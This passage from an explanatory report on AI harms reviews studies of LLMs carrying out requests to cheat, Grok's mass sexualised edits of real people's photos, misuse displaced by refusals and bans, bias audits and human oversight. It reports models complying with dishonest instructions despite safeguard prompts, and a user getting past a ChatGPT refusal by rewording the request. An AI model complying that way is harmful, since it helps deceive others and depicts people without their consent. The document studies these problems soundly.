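The 15% probably overstates the effect. Participants counted as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy, so someone who set it at random had a one-in-seven (14%) chance of counting as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of these categories. They also held in a second study, in which participants could choose whether to use the program and about half did.

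Delegating to artificial agents doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to pool money to avoid a shared loss.

### Do models refuse dishonest instructions?

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, both for a person and for an LLM. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants were not significantly more likely to ask the LLM to cheat than to ask the person. But the LLMs complied more often than people did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Across this task and a later one about taxes, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests, although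 refusing cost them money.

Fifty-five participants asked the machine to cheat as much as possible. If it complied 98% of the time, 54 of them would get what they wanted, compared with 22 if they had to rely on people who complied 40% of the time.

In the tax task, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income. The researchers took 35% of the declared income and gave it to the Red Cross, so participants kept more money if they declared less. The models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, perhaps because their training text contains more warnings about tax evasion than about dice.

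The researchers also tested three safeguard messages on the models. One said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third flatly prohibited misreporting. The researchers put each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's request. In the die task, only the prohibition at the end of the request made all four models refuse most of the time. GPT-4, the oldest model, also responded well to the other messages, but the three newer models usually still cheated.

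This result is discouraging for developers, who can easily add a general warning to a system prompt but can't write a separate prohibition for every kind of lie. However, the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The findings about people are more likely to last, because the program behind the dial wasn't an LLM. They suggest developers should avoid controls that let users ask for a result without saying how to get it. Developers could also make it easy for people to do a task themselves, which 74% of participants said they would prefer in future.

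### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot whose instructions xAI had repeatedly changed that year, would edit photographs of real people in response to requests such as "put her in a bikini". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. It estimated that 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

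The 3 million sexualized images are about 65% of everything Grok produced in that period. The estimate for images of children is less certain because the sample apparently contained only about 100 of them. Chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs and didn't determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who had consented, but even if 90% did, 300,000 would show people who hadn't.

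On 8–9 January, X limited the image feature to paying users. Fewer people could then use it, but the paywall didn't filter out harmful requests. X restricted the feature further on 14 January. According to Engadget, the standalone Grok app could reportedly still undress people in photographs, so anyone blocked on X could switch to another product from the same company.

The restrictions also did nothing about images that Grok had already made. SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform. These findings show that the problem continued, but measuring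 how far it shrank would require a second sample taken in the same way as CCDH's.

The UK communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January over sexual deepfakes generated by Grok. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in October.

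### Users or design?

X put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This is partly fair, since a man who asks for a picture of his colleague undressed knows what he is asking for.

But individual users can't explain the scale of the misuse. The law firm Taylor Wessing says in *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) that people had apparently used Grok this way for some time, and that the surge reportedly came after xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for images and video. It adds that Grok appears to have lacked safeguards against such pictures that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo had. If so, some users had wanted these images all along, and xAI's design made them much easier to get.

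Musk may have encouraged the trend too. Early on, he reposted generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The reposts gave users little reason to think the company objected to undressing people in photographs, although joining in a joke about famous men is not the same as approving of images of children.

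The prompts would help divide responsibility more precisely between users and xAI. If most users explicitly asked for sexual images, they share much of the blame with xAI, which granted the requests. If Grok often sexualised people when users had asked for some other change, xAI bears far more of the blame.

### Where do blocked users go?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. The reports are useful because outsiders can't see private conversations, but each company sees only its own service and chooses which cases to publish.

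OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest example of misuse that continued after a refusal. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching hashtags and cartoons online.

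OpenAI doesn't know what replaced ChatGPT. The user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, which are open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. They also mentioned 300 staff in one province, who could have planned a smear campaign without any AI. The campaign attracted very little attention, and one of its YouTube channels had no video with more than four views. This doesn't show that the refusal weakened it, because in OpenAI's other cases the popularity of the accounts that posted a message seemed to matter more than whether AI had written it.

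Other users come back to the same service or try a second one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news for supporters of a political party. After OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its platform, Anthropic also found an operator in Kenya who was generating political tweets in batches of 50. The operator may have moved to Claude after being banned by OpenAI, or may have been using both companies' models all along. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that malicious users were increasingly combining several models.

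Banning an account can also come too late. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The ban ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the finished platform kept running because it uses open-weight models on the agency's own computers. The consultant had designed it that way from the start, so the ban didn't cause the move to open-weight models.

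Some criminals use other people's accounts. Anthropic found hackers who stole companies' AI credentials and used them to run further attacks, so the victims paid for the computing and the activity appeared to be theirs. Banning such an account affects an innocent customer first.

The number of banned accounts doesn't show how much misuse moves elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026, for violations of every kind. Some of these accounts may belong to the same people, and the total doesn't show how many people stopped their misuse after a ban.

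The evidence is mixed on whether every serious offender will switch to an open-weight model. The Malian platform shows that such models are good enough for some purposes. But OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI blocks access from China, and the groups could have used Chinese models without getting around any block. OpenAI says it can't tell why they didn't. One plausible reason is that ChatGPT worked better for them, in which case losing it would have hindered them.

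### Why partial displacement can still reduce harm

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model, and each would succeed without safeguards. A new safeguard blocks 600 of them, but half of those blocked then succeed on other models. That leaves 400 successful attempts on the original model and 300 on others. The safeguard has moved some misuse to other models, but it has also reduced the total from 1,000 to 700.

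More generally, let *b* be the share of misuse that the safeguard blocks, *d* the share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere, and *h* the harm they do there compared with the harm they would have done on the original model. Then

reduction in total harm = *b*(1 − *dh*)

In the example, *b* is 0.6, *d* is 0.5 and *h* is 1, so harm falls by 30%. If the other models are half as useful, *h* is 0.5 and harm falls by 45%. Harm doesn't fall at all if everyone moves to something equally useful, and it rises if *dh* is greater than 1. That could happen if users moved to a model that refuses nothing and that no company monitors. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi only because the user kept coming back to ChatGPT.

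The companies' reports don't give *d* or *h*, and both probably vary a great deal between users. A police unit with hundreds of staff has the time and money to find another tool, while many casual users may not bother. The die experiment randomly assigned people to use the dial or report their rolls in person, and far more people cheated with the dial. Most of them would presumably have been honest without it, so removing such an easy way to cheat should stop them rather than send them looking for another. But the stakes were only a few cents, and someone who badly wants a fake picture of a former girlfriend may look harder.

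Researchers could have used the Grok restrictions to estimate *d* by sampling images from X, the standalone app and rival image generators before and after 14 January. If sexualised images had fallen by a million a week on X and risen by 200,000 elsewhere, about a fifth of the misuse would have moved.

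## Do bias audits find discrimination and get it corrected?

A bias audit is a structured test of an AI system for bias. Companies have corrected large errors within months of receiving an audit from outsiders who then named them publicly, but they mostly corrected what the auditors had measured. Auditors can also miss discrimination altogether if they combine the wrong cases. Journalists, regulators and researchers have been finding bias in Facebook's adverts since 2016, and each repair has left some of it in another part of the system.

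### Who does the audit, and what they can see

A company's own staff have the most access to its system and can correct faults before launch. But they also decide what to measure, and outsiders usually cannot check the results.

A hired auditor can examine only what its client or a court allows it to see. The consultancy Guidehouse has checked whether Facebook's owner, Meta, shows housing adverts evenly to men and women and to people of different races. According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the firm had no records of individual users, so it worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advert. Meta also proposed Guidehouse for the job and pays for its work. In the trial described earlier, this kind of arrangement made environmental auditors less accurate.

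Academics, journalists and campaigners usually have no more access than a customer. They can send photographs to a face-analysis product, or buy an advert and see who gets it. These tests can show that groups get different results, but rarely why. They may also be a poor way to find something that a developer has hidden on purpose. In Anthropic's auditing experiment, only one team was limited to a customer's access, and it was the only team that failed. Occasionally a company gives its records to independent researchers, who can then see much of what its own staff can.

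### Gender Shades

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Existing collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built a new one in which 45% of the faces were female and 46% had darker skin. They tested the products in May 2017 and sent the companies their results that December. In February 2018 they publicly named the companies.

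Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. They divided people into four groups by sex and skin colour. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
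|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results, and IBM took 66 days. Every product still made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women, but these three companies' error rates for them had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The errors didn't move to another of the four groups, and even light-skinned men, who had the least to gain, did as well as before or slightly better.

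The audit probably caused much of this improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when releasing their new versions, and neither would have wanted to look worse than the other. They couldn't have trained their products on the test photographs, because the researchers hadn't shared them. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos performed about as well as the other three companies had in 2017. That comparison is only suggestive, since nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too.

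Amazon's later results strengthen the case that audits lead companies to correct bias. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon released an updated product after the second audit. On a different set of photographs, the updated product had a gap of 0.5 points, and Microsoft's had a gap of 0.25. Clarifai, which neither audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points.

IBM also tested its new version on its own copy of the *Gender Shades* test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for dark-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who used all of the program's answers would have got an error rate closer to 17%.

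The repair was also narrow. *Saving Face* found that the companies with small gaps in guessing sex still had large gaps on other tasks, and suggests that public audits may encourage companies to fix only the task the auditors tested. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later examined 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. These wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match can make someone a suspect, which is usually worse than a program mistaking a woman for a man.

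Nothing suggests that the companies made these other tasks worse by fixing the first one, so the fix didn't move the bias to them. But IBM's effort to make its products more accurate on more kinds of faces did compromise other people's privacy. IBM built a new face-recognition dataset from photographs posted on Flickr by people who had no way to agree to being included.

### A hiring tool that was fair only in total

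The company pymetrics screens job applicants by having them play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trains a model on the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job and of players chosen at random from its database. The model scores every applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Employers are likely to reject the others without considering them further.

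Pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model. Its own researchers compared selection rates across all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidance. In a study that pymetrics funded, academics inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not block its findings. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.90. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the company's own result was correct for applicants as a whole.

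But US guidance applies to each job separately, and combining jobs can hide large gaps. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for warehouse jobs, and another 100 from each apply for finance jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 (B is worse off) |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (A is worse off) |
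| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

The total looks perfectly fair because group A's advantage in the warehouse cancels its disadvantage in finance. To check that such a gap isn't chance, Bommasani and colleagues calculated

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. A value of 1.96 or more counts as significant. For the finance jobs, *z* is 0.2 / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.02), or about 2.9. The tool therefore has an adverse impact on group A in finance and, by the same calculation, on group B in the warehouse.

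Combining results from different jobs can also make a fair tool look biased. For example, a tool might select 70% of each group's applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs. If most of group A applied for finance jobs and most of group B applied for warehouse jobs, group A would have a lower overall selection rate.

Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis for each position that had at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. With hundreds of positions to test, some would appear biased by chance, so they also applied a statistical correction. It sets a stricter standard for significance, so that on average no more than 5% of the positions flagged should be false alarms.

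| Applicants | Selection rate, all positions together | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | Positions with adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 |

The corrected count is the better estimate of how common the problem is. The uncorrected one may be more useful to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate, since a false alarm only leads to some extra checking. Even on the corrected count, 25.9% of black applicants' applications went to positions with an adverse impact on them, although only 10.6% of the positions tested had such an impact. One likely reason is that gaps are easier to detect in positions with many applicants. If the models for these positions had recommended black applicants at the same rate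 as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of black applicants' applications.

It isn't clear how a model that pymetrics had debiased could still have this effect. The people who applied for a particular job may have differed from those on whom the company balanced the model. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model similarly looked balanced in testing but was biased in use. The study also doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. It has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it can't show whether the games were job-related.

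About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Employers could refuse to let pymetrics collect this data, which would make an audit of their positions impossible. Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to be too low because they had to leave out every position with fewer than 30 applicants who gave their race. They are probably right about the number of positions and people affected, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race did better or worse than those who didn't.

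The researchers recommend that auditors test each position separately. The official guidance for New York City's law on hiring-tool audits appears to let vendors merge data from all their clients, which could hide this kind of gap. The researchers published their own audit in June 2026, more than three years after the last of these applications, which was too late to help the applicants.

### When many employers use the same vendor

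The study's title refers to "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms. If these algorithms underrate someone, all of those organisations may reject them. At pymetrics, 42 models screened applicants for more than one company. An applicant's game results also counted for other jobs for up to 330 days, so playing badly once could hurt their chances at those jobs for that long.

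Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average, so if each decision had been independent, about 3% (0.42⁴) would have got none. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. That is also much higher than independent decisions would produce, but only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so 4% is about 21 people.

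Some of this overlap would occur without a shared vendor, because applicants who are poorly suited to one job are often poorly suited to similar ones. Bommasani and colleagues tried to rule this out with data from an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large US companies. There, the number of applicants whom every company rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. But the economists designed the CVs to be about equally attractive, which removes most of the differences in ability that make real employers agree. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections.

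The researchers also had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. When the researchers assumed that people applied only for jobs connected with their actual choices, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. 84% of applicants had actually applied for only one position.

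Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture, in which employers share an algorithm, leaves more people without work. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up jobless either way. Rejection by one employer also doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first employer has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the next employer's list.

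Hedden and Raghavan's smallest example has three candidates and two employers, who each hire one person in turn. If the employers share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and any given candidate comes last and is left jobless in two of them. With two separate algorithms, there are 36 pairs of rankings, and the candidate is jobless in 12. If nothing is known about the algorithms, the chance of joblessness is one in three either way. By this argument, replacing one vendor with many would move joblessness to different people without reducing it. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination might be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm than in dozens.

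This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it considers unemployment at only one point in time. If the employers still share an algorithm next year, the same ten people could come last again. With different algorithms, some of them would probably find work while other people were rejected. Long-term unemployment does more damage than a short spell, so spreading the rejections more widely could reduce the total harm even if the number of jobless people stayed the same. Hedden and Raghavan accept another objection, that employers who all use one algorithm lose the benefit of several independent opinions, although an algorithm that combined those opinions could restore it.

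### Facebook's adverts: from targeting to delivery

People can't apply for a job or a flat they never hear about. In 2016, ProPublica reported that advertisers could use Facebook to discriminate, and the company promised a system to catch and review such adverts. The complaints continued. The US Justice Department later said Facebook had encouraged advertisers to target housing adverts by characteristics such as race, religion and sex, according to Reuters (2022).

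In 2019, Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil-rights groups. It stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode, first in the US and later in Canada and the EU. This removed an obvious way to exclude people, but advertisers could still use Special Ad Audience, a tool that found users who resembled people already on an advertiser's list. A landlord whose tenants were mostly white might therefore still reach a mostly white audience without asking for one. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that researchers who tested the tool found its audiences remained skewed despite the settlement.

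Facebook's software also decides which members of an audience see an advert. It runs an auction for each space on a user's screen and gives each advert a value:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user will respond + quality score

If Facebook's software predicts that men will click on an advert for lorry drivers more often than women will, the advert will win more auctions to appear on men's screens, even if the employer asked for it to be shown to everyone.

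In a 2019 study, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought pairs of Facebook adverts with the same targeting and found that the audiences differed by gender and race. The advertiser's choices couldn't explain these differences because they were identical for both adverts. The 2019 settlement had taken some control over who sees adverts away from advertisers, but it left similar control to Facebook's software. The study doesn't show whether this made delivery more skewed, because the researchers compared adverts with each other and not with results from before the settlement.

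### The variance reduction system

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled the case at the same time. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the law. It also stopped using Special Ad Audience for housing adverts and agreed to build a variance reduction system (VRS) to correct how it delivers them.

VRS compares two sets of figures. One is each group's share of all the adverts that Facebook recently showed to people in the advertiser's chosen audience. The other is the group's share of the times that Facebook showed this particular advert. The system then calculates

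variance = ½ × Σ |expected share − actual share|

If women should account for 50% of the views but account for 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, so a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men. When the variance is too high, VRS raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to win more auctions for the group that sees the advert too rarely. Meta knows most users' sex because they report it, but has to estimate their race from their surname and postcode.

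The settlement required most housing adverts to stay within certain limits. Guidehouse verified that Meta met every target between January and April 2024. The table gives the results for adverts with more than 1,000 views.

| | Share of adverts required | Share of adverts achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.9% |
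| Variance by race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, as expected, since both came from Meta's data. But when Guidehouse ran artificial data through Meta's process, the results led Meta to discover that it was sometimes sampling too few users, and Meta corrected this in January 2024.

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help. They bought 36 pairs of adverts for things like hair products, golf and university courses, and labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switches VRS on. Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The other 18 pairs tested gender, and the variance was already below 5% in 15 of them without VRS, so VRS had less to correct.

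The researchers couldn't see Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of adverts that had run with VRS. This made those adverts likely to look close to the target. But VRS also produced similar mixes of viewers for adverts whose audiences differed widely without it, which is good evidence that it works. The share of black viewers for the hair-product advert, for example, fell from 60–65% to about 43–44%.

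Meta had reduced the skew, but adverts with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more to reach each person. Users also missed adverts that they would otherwise have seen. In four of the six pairs for the hair-product advert, fewer people in both groups saw it. These effects seem avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits an advert's budget, and it reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost.

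The settlement's targets also have gaps that Meta could exploit. They are based on views instead of people, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as balanced. They also give every advert above the minimum size the same weight. Imana and colleagues illustrated this with data on political adverts, since Meta doesn't publish the same figures for housing. If Meta exempted the largest 19% of those adverts, as the target for race would allow, 79% of views would be exempt from the limit. There is no evidence that Meta does this, but Guidehouse's check of the targets might not reveal it.

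Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit adverts, where no court required it. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who has brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that correcting algorithmic bias had never been a question of feasibility: "It's a question of will." The experiment supports him, because the correction was much weaker for these adverts than for housing adverts. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advert as a job or credit advert, 55–60% of its viewers were black, not far from the result without VRS.

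### Job adverts in Europe

The US settlement covered housing adverts under US law, so it did not protect European jobseekers. The campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from a job site and advertised them on Facebook in the Netherlands, France and four other countries, using neutral words and pictures. Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to KVIA, a US television station.

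On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in job ads, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The institute didn't require proof that Meta had intended to discriminate. Once campaigners had documented the pattern, Meta had to show that its algorithm was not discriminating unlawfully, and it failed.

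Meta replied that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* quotes Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the groups that complained, as saying Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. The institute did not find discrimination by age. In late 2025 the French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also ruled that Meta's algorithms discriminated unlawfully and gave the company three months to correct this.

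Platforms defend this kind of delivery by saying that advertisers want to reach the people most likely to click. That may be a good reason for shoe adverts, but it is a poor one for job adverts, because how likely someone is to click is a poor guide to whether she could repair a car. A later audit of the employer can also miss the bias, because an impact ratio compares only the people who applied, which excludes a female mechanic who never saw the advert. If hiring tools became perfectly fair while adverts stayed skewed, audit results would improve, but many women would still not get the chance to apply.

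The European rulings established that Meta had discriminated, but they didn't correct anything by themselves. Somebody would have to run the same adverts again to find out whether delivery had changed, as Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test of face-analysis products.

The same is now true in the US. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that Meta would remain under court oversight until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended that period, Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets or report to Guidehouse, although the law against housing discrimination still applies. It is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS as it was, weakened it or replaced it with something cheaper for advertisers. Outsiders can check without Meta's permission. Repeating all 36 pairs of adverts in Imana's main experiment, at $20 per advert, would cost about $1,440.

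## Does a human reviewer catch what the system gets wrong?

Many laws rely on a person to review the system's recommendations and catch mistakes in individual cases. In experiments, reviewers have copied a biased system's recommendations and have rejected good advice to suit their own preferences. Review seems to work better when the system is already fair and the reviewer does some of the thinking independently.

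### What a reviewer is for, and what she needs

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Such rules are common. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made without a person, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" oversight.

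Lawmakers want a reviewer to catch errors and bias, and to consider circumstances that no rule anticipated. If the city's hiring tool rejects a woman because of a three-year gap in her CV, a reviewer might read that she spent those years caring for her father.

To do this, the reviewer needs time. The tool rejects 1,110 of the city's 1,500 applicants, so checking every rejection would take 18.5 hours at one minute each and 185 hours at ten minutes each. She also needs to see the CV and the reasons for the score, know enough about housing inspection to judge them, and have the authority to overrule the tool. She needs a reason to use that authority, too. If her manager asks for an explanation whenever she disagrees with the tool but never when she agrees, she will soon learn to agree with it.

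Even a reviewer who has all this may defer to the system and check less for herself, a tendency called automation bias. She may miss a problem because the system raised no alert (an omission error), or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (a commission error). Green cites research showing that automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to check the system.

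### How closely people follow biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 Americans screen CVs for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each of 1,526 scenarios, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, and another two were both black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In the remaining scenarios, participants had therefore picked either both white candidates and one of the other two, or one white candidate and both of the others.

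The AI's advice was simulated. In some scenarios it was as biased as three real language models had been in a similar test, or equally biased in the other direction. In others it recommended candidates of only one race. The table gives the estimated share of choices that included both white candidates.

| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
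| Usually favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Usually favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommended only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did when its advice was moderately biased, and they resisted the advice only slightly when the bias was extreme. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

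The experiment is strong evidence that a biased system can sway people who would otherwise choose evenly. But the candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have passed over a clearly better candidate. Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations, which makes a pattern hard to spot. Real reviewers can have the same difficulty, because a recommendation to interview two white men may be sensible for one job even when it is part of a large bias across a thousand jobs.

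Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how quickly people link, for example, white people with high status. Employers already use such tests in bias training. Taking one beforehand seemed to make choices up to 13% less stereotyped, but no direct comparison between groups was statistically significant, so the effect may be small or absent.

Scepticism about the AI helped participants resist some of its biased advice, but not all of it. Those who called the advice unimportant barely changed their choices when it followed the usual stereotypes, recommending only white candidates for high-status jobs or only non-white candidates for low-status jobs. But their choices shifted by 49 percentage points when the advice reversed those stereotypes. They may have missed this bias because they were looking for the more familiar kind.

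In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says she doesn't want to "place all the responsibility on people using AI". Her results support this view, since participants treated the races about equally when the AI's advice was balanced.

### When professionals overrule the system

Wilson's participants were members of the public. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

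The researchers had other volunteers add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then showed each professional 12 pairs of these volunteers and asked them to choose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more. About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the rest got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

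The professionals made little use of either AI. Even when the AI strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Departing from the AI's recommendations didn't improve their decisions. Applicants chosen by lenders with the generic AI repaid 110 points on average, compared with 109 for those chosen by lenders without an AI and 120 for those the AI recommended.

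The generic AI still influenced whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, while choices shifted towards men and further towards Germans with the generic AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the result as discrimination against women. In the longer report, this reversal in gender preference was most pronounced among male professionals.

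The professionals' own preferences also affected their decisions. Before the task, 60% said they preferred German applicants, and people from each country tended to prefer applicants from their own. Those who stated a preference acted on it to about the same degree with a fair AI, a discriminatory AI or no AI. The researchers found no sign that a fair score helped prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, as they had worried it might. A fair AI therefore removed one bias from the decisions without removing the reviewers' other biases.

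Adding up numbers isn't much like a real job, and the professionals stood to earn only a few euros. But the follow-up interviews suggest why review might also fail at work. The 13 volunteers interviewed put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without that feedback, reviewers can't learn which overrides were mistakes.

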